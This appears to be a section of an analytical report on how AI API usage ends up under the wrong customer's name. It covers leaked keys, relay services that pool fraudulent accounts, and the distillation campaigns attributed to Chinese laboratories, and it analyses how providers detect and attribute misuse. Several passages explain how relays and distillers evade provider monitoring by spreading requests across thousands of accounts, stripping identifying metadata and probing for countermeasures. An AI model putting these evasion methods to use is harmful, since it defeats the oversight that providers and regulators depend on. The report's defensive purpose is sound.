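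**Secret scanning** looks for keys in published code. It can find one within moments, and GitGuardian immediately emails the person who published it. It sent 2.5 million such emails in 2025. But a key works until somebody revokes it, and 64 per cent of the valid credentials that GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in 2026. Scanning public code also won't find a key that malware took from a laptop.

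LiteLLM's staff accidentally published a master key on 27 May 2026. They noticed the mistake and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later, which led to the poisoned release. Scanning for leaked keys may therefore not shorten the period of false records unless someone also revokes the keys it finds.

**Automatic revocation** disables a leaked key without waiting for a person to act. If a scanner reports the key directly to the provider, the provider can disable it within minutes, possibly before anyone has used it. But Unit 42 has also seen thieves use accidentally exposed credentials within minutes. Revocation also depends on the provider learning of the leak. After the OpenCode breach, Anthropic revoked the keys it considered compromised, but some users had already been charged.

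Revoking a leaked key also cuts off the customer. A shop's AI assistant might stop working on a busy Saturday because a developer published a key by mistake. When Google detected misuse after the OpenCode breach, it suspended whole projects, which would stop the owner's legitimate requests as well as the thief's. Revocation still seems the better choice when a key is certainly public, because delay adds to the bill and to the usage wrongly recorded as the customer's.

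**Spending caps** limit the amount of false usage rather than its duration. Suppose the firm that spends $100,000 a month sets a cap of $150,000, and a thief spending at Mandiant's rate arrives halfway through the month, when the firm has spent $50,000. The thief uses up the remaining $100,000 in 48 minutes. If the firm then replaces the key, raises the cap and finishes the month as usual, the thief accounts for half of the usage on its record, compared with 91 per cent without a cap, and the stolen amount falls from $1 million to $100,000. A daily cap would stop the thief sooner but might also block the firm's own usage on a busy day.

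The spending cap has to be set at the provider. The Hacker News pointed out that a budget set in Console couldn't limit a thief who had copied the key, because it applies only to requests that pass through Console. An alert is weaker than a cap because somebody has to notice it and respond. Neither is much help against an intruder with an administrator's credentials, who can remove both.

**Key rotation** means replacing keys on a schedule. If a thief copies a key at a random point in its life, it will have half its life left on average:

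- A 30-day key works for another 15 days.
- A seven-day key works for another three and a half days.
- A one-hour credential works for another 30 minutes.

With a seven-day key, Fenwick's stranger would have used about 75 million tokens on average before the key expired, instead of 600 million. Rotation does much less against a fast thief, who could spend over $60,000 in the last half hour before a one-hour credential expires. It also fails if the intruder still has a way in. In one break-in that Microsoft (2026) investigated, malicious code copied each new provider key as staff entered it, so replacing the key would have given the intruder the new one. Any keys and service accounts the intruder has created also keep working after the company replaces the original key.

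Users who deleted their keys from Console after the breach still had to revoke them with the provider that issued them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because the copies would otherwise have kept working.

Stopping the thief doesn't correct the usage that the provider has already recorded. OpenAI said it was refunding the credits that strangers had used in the OpenCode attack, which implies that someone identified which requests weren't the customers' own. The developers in Mexico said Google offered them no reduction, and its spokesperson replied that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials. A provider could make the developers pay and still mark the usage as disputed, so that a regulator adding up their compute would know to leave it out.

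## Resale of access through pools of accounts

Some stolen access ends up with unauthorised resellers called relay services. Chinese developers call them transfer stations, and some researchers call them shadow APIs. The buyer pays the relay and sends requests to its server. The relay forwards each request through one of the accounts it controls and returns the answer, so the model provider's records show the account but not the buyer.

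To a buyer, a relay looks much like OpenRouter. But providers know that OpenRouter is a reseller and can ask it about a suspicious request. A relay's accounts look like ordinary customers, so a provider has no reason to think that anyone else is using an account until it discovers that the account belongs to a relay.

### Who buys from relays, and why

Many buyers have no authorised way to use the models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by firms based there. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a market that serves professors, students, programmers, hobbyists, companies, app developers and smaller resellers. Qian argues that American officials and Anthropic have misread this market by concentrating on a few AI laboratories. Her account relies partly on informal conversations,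 so it is better evidence of how the market works than of its size.

Low prices also attract people. Relays usually charge about one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, and Qian puts the typical discount at 70 to 90 per cent. Even a programmer who could open an official account might therefore prefer a relay.

Some buyers want anonymity. In *free tokens for sale*, the identity-management company Okta notes that many of these sellers accept cryptocurrency and ask for no personal details, and that a relay can hide the buyer's network address from the provider. The buyer is less anonymous to the relay's operator, who can read every prompt.

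Relays can also make usage appear to come from the wrong country. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and Qian suggests that some of it came from China. Nobody has published a figure for that share, and Singapore also has many technology companies with their own reasons to use Claude. But a regulator that added up compute by the customer's stated country would attribute all of it to Singapore.

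### How a relay can charge so little

Chinese developers describe the business as "one fish, three meals", meaning that a relay can make money from the same request in three ways. It can get tokens cheaply by collecting free trial credits, using student discounts and other people's spare allowances, or dividing a flat-price subscription among several buyers. Some relays also use stolen cards or credentials, though Qian could not establish how many. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds that resellers send requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots, which have the same weakness as Fenwick's website assistant.

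A relay can also cheat the buyer by answering with a cheaper model or charging for too many tokens. And it can keep the prompts and answers to sell as training data. Developers told Qian that some relays do this, but she found no proof that they do it systematically.

Resold logs would be a serious problem for anyone tracking distillation. Suppose a programmer uses Claude through a relay to fix some code, and the relay sells the conversation to a laboratory. Anthropic meters the tokens once, under an account in the relay's pool. Because the laboratory gets Claude's output without sending a request, the laboratory wouldn't appear even in the relay's usage log.

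Okta investigated a small relay called Poison Claude, which sold access to several Claude models for 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. Its operators said on their website that they added accounts with bonus credits to a pool and sent each request to one of them. Their example was the $100 in credit that Amazon offers new AWS customers, who can spend it on Bedrock. Okta thought such accounts had probably been opened fraudulently. A status page that the operators had left open showed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active. Okta doesn't give the number of accounts in the pool or the number of tokens they used.

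At the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and with four input tokens for every output token, an account's $100 free credit buys about 14 million tokens. A buyer who wanted a billion tokens a month would therefore use up the credit on roughly 72 accounts each month. The buyer would pay the relay between $360 and $1,080 for tokens officially priced at $7,200. AWS would record 72 new customers who had each tried Bedrock and spent their free credit. Poison Claude sold older models, so the real numbers would differ somewhat.

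### One buyer across many accounts

A pool divides each buyer's usage among many accounts and mixes many buyers' usage in each account. Suppose a relay has 500 accounts and 1,000 buyers. One buyer uses a billion tokens in a month, and the other 999 use about 4 million each. If the relay spreads the requests evenly, each account shows about 10 million tokens, of which 2 million belong to the heavy buyer.

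No account stands out. Even if the provider found all 500 accounts, it could tell from their totals only that 5 billion tokens had gone through the relay, not that one buyer had used a fifth of them. To learn that, it would have to sort the requests by content or get the relay's customer records.

The gateway software that does this is freely available, and companies legitimately use the same kind of software to share several keys among their own staff. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai et al., 2026) tested five open-source gateways connected to OpenAI and Anthropic and found that none gave each customer a separate credential with the provider by default. Pooled traffic therefore doesn't prove resale. A legitimate gateway with a thousand users may produce a similar record, though it would normally use accounts in its owner's name.

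Even a relay's own records might not show a buyer's true usage. For *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues sent identical requests to official APIs and to 20 intermediary services, some of which may be authorised. Five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. The researchers confirmed from the account balance that one of the five charged for the extra tokens.

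The service may have added its own long instructions to each request, in which case the model processed the extra tokens and they belong in any estimate of compute. Or it may have made up the extra tokens, in which case they don't belong in the estimate. The researchers couldn't tell from the outside which had happened.

### The CISPA audit

The best-known study of relays is *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit from CISPA, a German information security research centre. The researchers began with papers accepted by two large AI conferences in 2024, ICLR and ACL. Of these, 2,113 had published code, and 92 of those projects called a language model through an API. In 21 of the 92, the code sent requests to a relay instead of the official address. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same relay addresses, noted any new relays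 in those projects, and repeated the search until they found no more.

Researchers identified 17 relay services in the code of 187 research papers. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of them. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where official access to some models is restricted. Because the search began with academic code, it would have missed relays that sell only to companies or hobbyists.

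Individuals who did not openly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Only one service had a verifiable registration with the Chinese authorities, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. A provider or regulator seeking a relay's customer records would often have nobody to ask.

The researchers then tested three of the services, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. They bought access to eight models from each, which made 24 endpoints, and used LLMmap to check which model was answering. LLMmap sends a set of questions, compares the answers with those of 60 known models, and names the closest match. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the model on sale. Three more matched the right model but were unusually far from it. Qian describes the study as an audit of 17 services, but the researchers warn against applying these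 results to the other 14.

The 11 failures are quite a mixed group:

| Closest match | Endpoints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A small open-weight model from another developer | 4 | GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B |
| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 | GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o |
| The same developer's model without its reasoning mode | 2 | DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek-Chat |
| An older version of the same model | 1 | DeepSeek-Chat matched a version from March 2025 |

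The matches with small open-weight models look most like fraud, because those models cost far less to run. Matches with a larger or newer model are harder to explain as fraud. One service charged seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, enough to supply the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash at a profit. Another service's Gemini 2.0 Flash also matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it charged less than the official price for 2.0 Flash, so it would have lost money on the substitution unless it got its access very cheaply.

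### What a failed check does not prove

A failed fingerprint check doesn't show which model produced the answers. LLMmap can identify only models on its list, and a relay's hidden instructions or changed settings might make the right model look like a different one. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose fingerprint matched GLM-4-9B, but their scores on a hard mathematics test were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's. A model with 9 billion parameters would probably have done much worse, so LLMmap may have identified the wrong substitute, or there may have been no substitute.

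False alarms are unlikely to explain most of the failures. When the researchers ran LLMmap on six endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3 per cent of the time and missed substitutions 5 per cent of the time. At the 3 per cent rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm. But the test endpoints were simpler than commercial relays, so the error rate on relays may be higher.

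A failure also does not show that the operator meant to deceive anyone. One of the three services bought from more than 54 suppliers, and any of those suppliers could have made the substitution before the request reached a model.

Passing the check doesn't prove that a service is honest either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, but its score on a set of medical questions was about 37 per cent through the services, compared with about 84 per cent on the official API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have used the real model but turned down its reasoning to save money.

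Price doesn't seem to reliably indicate how closely a service matches the official model. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between an endpoint's price and how far its accuracy fell. Wu and colleagues found that answers differed from the official model's at seven of ten cheap services, compared with two of ten that charged the official price or more. The gap is large, but with so few services it could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When they repeated 35 of their tests 11 to 18 days later, seven results changed.

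When a relay answers requests with a substitute open-weight model on its own server, those requests never reach the provider, so the relay's sales can't replace the provider's records for tracking compute. The fingerprint also doesn't reveal who owned the accounts behind the relay, or whether they were stolen, fraudulent or bought normally.

### Anthropic's 24,000 accounts

The largest published case of pooled access involves distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges: more than 150,000 by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax.

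The laboratories got their access through commercial relays, which ran accounts on Anthropic's own API and on other companies' cloud platforms and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't explain how far these accounts overlap with the 24,000, so adding the two figures could count some accounts twice.

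Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions. It relied on network addresses, the metadata sent with requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. The evidence was different for each laboratory:

- DeepSeek's accounts sent similar requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic traced them to particular researchers through the metadata.
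- Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made the campaign harder to recognise. The metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. Anthropic found this campaign while it was still running and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. It also has a commercial interest, since the three companies are its competitors, and it used the disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. Still, a link to named researchers is much more specific than a guess based on the volume or country of the traffic, and the link would be hard to explain if the accounts had nothing to do with DeepSeek.

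### The American advisory and China's reply

The US government followed with broader accusations. In April, the White House warned of distillation through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Shepard (2026) recalls in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of using thousands more fraudulent accounts. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

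The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of output from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over official APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators and relays so that no single provider would see the whole campaign. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reported that central systems routed each request according to availability and operators removed identifying information on the way. Some companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them. StepFun organised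 its access around pools of employees' accounts, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Subscriptions make the counting even harder because a provider may meter them differently from API requests, and a tracker who collected only API records would miss them. The advisory also recommends ways for providers to detect and hinder these campaigns.

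The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew. SecureWorld points out that this is an inference and that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state organised anything. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

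China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) rejected the accusations the next day, saying they had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, said that American companies had distilled Chinese models extensively, and accused the United States of protecting a monopoly. It criticised the geographical restrictions in some American companies' terms as unfair, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The ministry didn't discuss the fraudulent accounts or the hidden routing in its statement.

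The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that AI companies commonly use it in ordinary research. The agencies object to the scale of the campaigns and to how the accused companies got access. China's defence of the technique doesn't address those objections, though a general denial is hard to test while the evidence remains unpublished.

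### How much distillation explains

The agencies also called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, not just a supplement. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Nobody has published a comparison of one of these models with the same model trained without outputs from American models, which would settle the question.

Scale alone is weak evidence. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, they totalled 750 million tokens, which would cost about $5,400 at the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. On this estimate, the exchanges that Anthropic found would have added about 0.1 per cent to the published cost. DeepSeek may have made many more that Anthropic didn't find, and the agencies accuse it of using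 other companies' models too.

A small number of tokens can still be valuable. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against criteria and used the grades to train its own model. A grade may be only a few tokens long, but the developer can use it to decide which of its model's attempts to reinforce. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model also suggests that its staff valued the outputs.

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios raised a different doubt, arguing that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as American companies get better at detecting and limiting distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Overall, the published evidence supports the claim that some Chinese laboratories collected American models' outputs on a large scale, but it does not support any particular estimate of how much better their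 models became.

### Campaigns too small for a threshold

The campaigns that Anthropic described were large by the standards of fraud but small in compute. Anthropic didn't publish token counts, so an estimate has to assume an average length for each exchange. With 5,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges come to:

16 × 10^6 × 5,000 = 8 × 10^10 tokens

Together, the campaigns would take 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP on a model with 100 billion active parameters, at two FLOP per parameter for each token. That is 0.16 per cent of the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

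| Laboratory | Exchanges | Tokens | FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 7.5 × 10^8 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 0.0015% |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 1.7 × 10^10 | 3.4 × 10^21 | 0.034% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 6.5 × 10^10 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.13% |
| Total | 16 million | 8 × 10^10 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 0.16% |

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed length of an exchange. Coding agents can send very long requests, but if exchanges averaged 50,000 tokens, the total would rise to only 1.6 per cent of 10^25 FLOP. The average would have to exceed 3 million tokens for the total to reach 10^25 FLOP.

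A much lower threshold would flag the campaigns' total, but it would also flag many honest customers. In eight months, the business in the earlier example, which used 10 billion tokens a month, would use as many tokens as all three campaigns combined. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenRouter reports handling more than 200 trillion tokens a month, and the campaigns' total is 0.04 per cent of that.

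Limits on each account work no better. Divided among 24,000 accounts, 80 billion tokens is about 3.3 million per account over the whole period, or $24 worth at the price of Claude Opus 5.5. That is less than a quarter of the $100 credit that AWS gives new customers. A limit low enough to stop these accounts would also stop many people just trying out the model. Moonshot's accounts would have used more than this average, because it spread its 3.4 million exchanges over only hundreds of accounts. Each would have used somewhere between 17 million and 85 million tokens, which is still modest for a business.

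A relay can also respond to a lower limit by opening more accounts. If the provider cut off every account at a million tokens, the same campaigns would need 80,000 accounts instead of 24,000. Only 80 accounts would have been enough to avoid an ID check that started above a billion tokens a month, so the relays probably wanted the rest for other reasons, such as collecting free credits, replacing banned accounts and serving other buyers.

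Linking the accounts would therefore help by revealing an unusual pattern of use. Eighty billion tokens is an ordinary total for a large business, but it is much less ordinary for a business to spread that work over thousands of accounts in different names, with shared payment methods and nearly identical prompts.

### Identity at sign-up and attribution afterwards

The 24,000 accounts passed whatever checks Anthropic made when they were opened. Fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, and Anthropic has since strengthened verification for all three. The case does not show how well government ID checks work, because Anthropic introduced them two months after it disclosed the case.

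ID checks would probably have made accounts more expensive for resellers without ending the trade. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to complete verification in person, and cites an earlier black market in iris scans for the identity project Worldcoin, where scans sold for under $30. If a verified identity for Claude cost $30, that would be more than the $24 of tokens that the average account used. A relay would then have a reason to run fewer accounts and use each one more heavily, which might make the accounts easier to notice.

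The resulting record could be more misleading than an anonymous one, because someone who trusted the ID check would attribute a Chinese laboratory's compute to a recruit in Africa or Latin America.

Anthropic identified the laboratories from records of what the accounts did after they opened. It used network addresses, payment details and request metadata to link accounts that appeared unrelated, and traced some of the metadata to individual employees at the laboratories. To do this, Anthropic had to keep the records long enough to compare them. It hasn't said how long it kept them, or how much of the evidence came from prompts that a 30-day limit would have deleted.

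Anthropic relied heavily on metadata to attribute distillation to particular laboratories. This method may work less well in future. The American agencies say that Chinese companies now automatically remove identifying details from requests before they reach the provider. If a relay does this well and mixes a laboratory's requests with those of its other buyers, the provider may still recognise the pool and the distillation but be unable to tell which laboratory received the answers.

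## Finding false attributions and estimating the error

When a customer may have signed up under a false name, the provider has to look for signs of it in how the account is used. It can find many suspicious accounts this way, but almost every suspicious pattern also has an innocent explanation.

### Evidence that usage belongs to someone else

The easiest sign to understand is a change in how an account is used. Fenwick's assistant answers shoppers' questions, mostly during the day. If the account starts sending long programming tasks all night, a stranger may have the key. According to Help Net Security, the American agencies' September advisory lists several similar signs, including usage that never pauses, new subscriptions that go straight to their maximum, and sudden changes in the identifying details sent with requests.

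Fenwick might also have hired a programmer. The comparison also requires a period of normal use, which an account in a relay's pool may never have had. For such accounts, the provider can compare the customer with similar customers. The agencies suggest looking closely at individual subscriptions that do as much work as a large company.

Accounts that behave alike may have one user behind them. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data. Any business might send that prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. It has since built tools to recognise such patterns. Unconnected people can also send matching prompts, because thousands may copy one from the same tutorial, and everyone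 who uses a particular coding tool sends that tool's standard instructions.

Shared payment or infrastructure data is usually stronger evidence. It shows that the accounts are connected, though not always that anything is wrong. A marketing agency may pay for 30 clients' accounts, and a whole university may reach the provider through a few network addresses.

Outside reports can supply facts that the provider can't learn on its own. For example, Fenwick knows whether it ran a programming project in April, and another provider may have already traced the same card to a relay. Outside reports can also be wrong, since a customer with an embarrassing bill has a reason to blame the usage on a thief.

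Most of this evidence is better for ruling out a named user than for identifying the real one. The night-time programming tasks suggest that Fenwick wasn't the user, but they don't show who was. A high volume of use also proves little by itself. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that large companies' ordinary work can produce some of the same signals as distillation.

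### Why most alarms can be false

Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading American AI companies have had mixed success against misuse and have to balance prevention with easy access to their products. Part of the difficulty is that when misuse is rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms.

Suppose a provider has 1 million accounts, of which 0.5 per cent are misused. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the misused accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

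| | Misused | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 9,950 | 14,450 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 985,050 | 985,550 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,500 of the 14,450 flags are right, or 31 per cent. The detector is wrong about just 1 honest account in 100, but there are 199 honest accounts for every misused one. In general, if p is the share of accounts that are misused, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags, then:

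share of flags that are right = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Catching more of the misuse hardly changes the share of flags that are right. Even if the detector caught every misused account, only 33 per cent of its flags would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise the share to 82 per cent. Running the detector unchanged on a group in which misuse is more common would also raise it, to about 83 per cent if 5 per cent of the group's accounts were misused.

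The provider could also apply a second test to the flagged accounts. If that test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would leave 4,050 misused accounts and about 100 honest ones, so 98 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. But the mistakes are often related. If an honest company runs a huge job overnight, one test may flag it for the volume and the other for the timing. If half of the honest accounts that failed the first test also failed the second, only 45 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. A second test therefore helps most when it uses a different kind of evidence, such as payment data when the first test examined behaviour.

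### Whether to suspend a flagged customer

If the provider suspended every flagged account in the example, it would cut off 9,950 honest customers to stop 4,500 cases of misuse. Some of those customers would have built products on the model, and the users of those products would lose service too.

Many of the 4,500 misused accounts may also belong to victims. If a stranger has Fenwick's key, the provider can block the key and leave the rest of the account working, whereas suspending the account would punish Fenwick for the theft. An account that a relay opened for resale has no honest owner to protect, so the provider loses little by closing it. Staff can't tell which response is appropriate if a detector only labels both accounts "misused".

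A provider does better to treat a flag as a reason to investigate. It can ask Fenwick whether it has started a new project, and an honest customer can often answer with its own server logs. Asking may warn a relay, but the provider can cap the account at its current usage while it waits. If a bill is growing by $100,000 an hour, the provider may have to act before it gets an answer. Blocking one key for an afternoon is then easier to defend than closing an account permanently, because the provider can reverse the block.

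Investigating the 14,450 flagged accounts at 20 minutes each would take about 4,800 hours, or a week's work for 120 people. A provider that mainly wants to count compute can start with the heaviest users. If 1,000 of the flagged accounts had used 90 per cent of the flagged tokens, staff could check those in about 330 hours. That order would suit a regulator interested in totals, but the developer with a $180 monthly budget would be checked last.

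### Quietly giving suspects worse answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend an alternative to suspension. Their advisory, which followed the distillation campaigns by Chinese laboratories, asks American AI companies to immediately improve detection, including through stronger identity checks, to subtly alter the answers they give to suspects, and to share what they find with one another.

To make its answers less useful for training other models, a provider can limit how deeply its model reasons, have it reach a correct answer by a different route, or make its style inconsistent. The provider can also move a customer it suspects of distillation to a less capable model without telling them. Where it has confirmed malicious distillation, the advisory allows it to alter the answers without telling the operator. The agencies say providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about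 such changes.

The case for secrecy is that a distiller who learns of the change can go elsewhere. An operator whose account is suspended knows at once that the provider has found it, whereas bad training data might do damage for weeks.

SecureWorld objects that providers may have trouble telling a distiller from a large business or someone running a benchmark, so they can both flag honest customers and miss distillers. Now that the practice is public, honest heavy users may wonder whether their answers have been downgraded. In the example above, a provider that degraded the answers to every flagged account would give worse service to more than two honest customers for each misused account. A suspended customer can complain, but one whose answers were quietly degraded might spend a month looking for a fault in its own software.

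The secrecy may also hide countermeasures from honest customers better than from the Chinese companies they target. According to the advisory, these companies already test the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. Few honest customers run such tests. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers, but it hasn't published evidence that they achieve both.

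Silent downgrading can also leave the wrong model in the usage record, unless the provider notes internally which one ran. A provider can exempt evaluators only if it knows who they are. But an auditor who wants to see what ordinary customers receive would have to buy access anonymously, and heavy testing from an unknown account could look like distillation.

The advisory's other technical suggestion is differential privacy, which here means adding controlled noise to the model's answers to make its abilities harder to copy. A provider could add noise to every customer's answers without having to identify suspects, but stronger protection can make those answers less accurate. The agencies suggest combining differential privacy with rate limits and monitoring.

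I would expect honest customers to accept quiet degradation more readily if it applied only to confirmed cases.

 

### Sharing evidence between companies

The third recommendation is meant to reveal campaigns spread over several providers. The agencies suggest sharing network addresses, domains, the names of third-party services, query volumes and timing patterns. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities.

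Nobody has settled how this should work across the industry. SecureWorld notes that competing laboratories have no established way to share information at this level, and that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise it or what legal protection the companies would get. In April, the White House had promised to share information about distillation attacks and help companies coordinate, but writers at Lawfare, a website on law and national security, found the specific commitments underwhelming.

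Ansari compares the monitoring of AI use with the international rules against money laundering, which more than 200 jurisdictions have adopted over about thirty years. Because criminals can move money across borders, governments built the Egmont Group, a network through which their financial intelligence units cooperate. Ansari argues that AI monitoring without similar coordination would face the same evasion, with no comparable response.

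Sharing flags also spreads mistakes. If the provider in the example sent all its flags to four competitors, 9,950 honest customers could come under suspicion at five companies instead of one. The companies might then treat repeated flags as independent evidence. Suppose the first provider flags a translation agency, the second flags it because of the first provider's warning, and the first takes the second's flag as support. Two companies now suspect the agency based on one piece of evidence. Sharing the evidence itself, with its source and date, would let each company judge it and recognize evidence that it had originally supplied.

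### Putting a range on a usage report

A provider that reports its customers' compute should also estimate how much of it is under the wrong name. Counting flags won't do. The detector in the example flagged 14,450 accounts when only 5,000 were misused. In principle, the provider can correct for this:

misused accounts = (flags − f × all accounts) ÷ (c − f)

With the right error rates, that gives (14,450 − 10,000) ÷ 0.89, or 5,000 misused accounts. But the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, f. If the provider believed f was 0.8 per cent, it would estimate about 7,200, and at 1.2 per cent, about 2,800. The catch rate is uncertain too, because providers can measure it only on misuse they already know about, which was probably easier to find.

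Checking a random sample by hand avoids much of this. The provider first divides its metered compute into three shares:

- **Confirmed** compute has evidence beyond the account name to support the attribution, such as a match with the customer's own logs.
- **Doubtful** compute has a name, but something suggests that the name may be wrong, or the provider has too little evidence to support it.
- **Unattributed** compute has no usable name. The 600 million tokens that the provider took off Fenwick's total belong here.

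Suppose a provider processes 100 trillion tokens in a month on a model with 100 billion active parameters, which takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It finds that 80 per cent of this compute is confirmed, 16 per cent doubtful and 4 per cent unattributed. Staff then draw 400 random blocks of a million tokens from the confirmed share and another 400 from the doubtful share, and investigate who was responsible for each block.

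Auditors should sample blocks of tokens rather than accounts. A random sample of 400 accounts out of a million would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including any of the 20 largest customers, who might account for much of the compute. If auditors sample blocks of tokens, a customer who uses a thousand times as many tokens as another is a thousand times as likely to be picked on each draw.

In the doubtful sample, staff find that 240 blocks have the right name and 100 have the wrong one. They can't decide about the other 60, perhaps because the provider has already deleted the text. The share under the wrong name is therefore 25 per cent if all the undecided blocks are right and 40 per cent if they are all wrong. Sampling adds a margin of roughly:

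2 × √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

where s is the share found and n the number of blocks. That is 4 or 5 percentage points here, so the full range is about 21 to 45 per cent. The confirmed sample has 4 wrong names, or 1 per cent, with a range of about 0.3 to 2.5 per cent.

| Share of compute | Part of the total | Result for 400 blocks | Under the wrong name, as part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 80% | 4 wrong | 0.2% to 2.0% |
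| Doubtful | 16% | 100 wrong, 60 undecided | 3.3% to 7.2% |
| Unattributed | 4% | No name to check | None |

The provider could then report that 3.5 to 9.2 per cent of its compute is probably under the wrong name and another 4 per cent has no name. The misattributed part is between 7 × 10^23 and 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the ends of the two ranges makes the result slightly wider than necessary, which seems a reasonable precaution.

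Checking 1,600 doubtful blocks instead of 400 would halve the sampling margin, but 15 per cent of the blocks would still be undecided, so keeping better evidence would narrow the range more. The range applies only to the total, so one customer's figure may be exactly right while a thief used almost all the compute attributed to another.

### Why confirmed thefts are only a lower bound

A theft usually enters the count only after someone notices it, reports it and finds enough evidence to confirm it, so some cases drop out at each step. A victim who notices a small theft may replace the key without reporting it, and a late report may leave the provider with too little text to judge by, as in Fenwick's case.

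A provider can use two separate lists of thefts to estimate roughly how many are on neither list. Suppose victims report 300 thefts in a year and the provider's own monitoring finds 400, with 60 on both lists, making 640 confirmed cases. The monitoring found 60 of the 300 thefts that victims reported, or 20 per cent. If it also found 20 per cent of all thefts, there were about 2,000, more than three times the confirmed number.

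Even 2,000 is probably too low. A theft that produces a large bill is easier for both the victim and the provider to notice, so monitoring is likely to catch less than 20 per cent of unreported thefts. The method also leaves out accounts that a relay opened itself, which have no victim to report them.

### Errors fall on the users who matter most

A small overall error in attribution can hide a very large error among customers who have reason to conceal their use. An honest translation company has no such reason, so its record is probably accurate. But a laboratory that isn't allowed to buy access has to use someone else's name, and a customer who wants to stay below a reporting threshold has reason to divide its use among several names.

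Suppose that barred laboratories use 1 trillion of the provider's 100 trillion tokens, and that 90 per cent of their use is under other names. Only 0.9 per cent of the provider's tokens are then under the wrong name, so the provider's report would be more than 99 per cent accurate overall. But a regulator that wanted to know how much the barred laboratories used would see 100 billion tokens, a tenth of the true figure.

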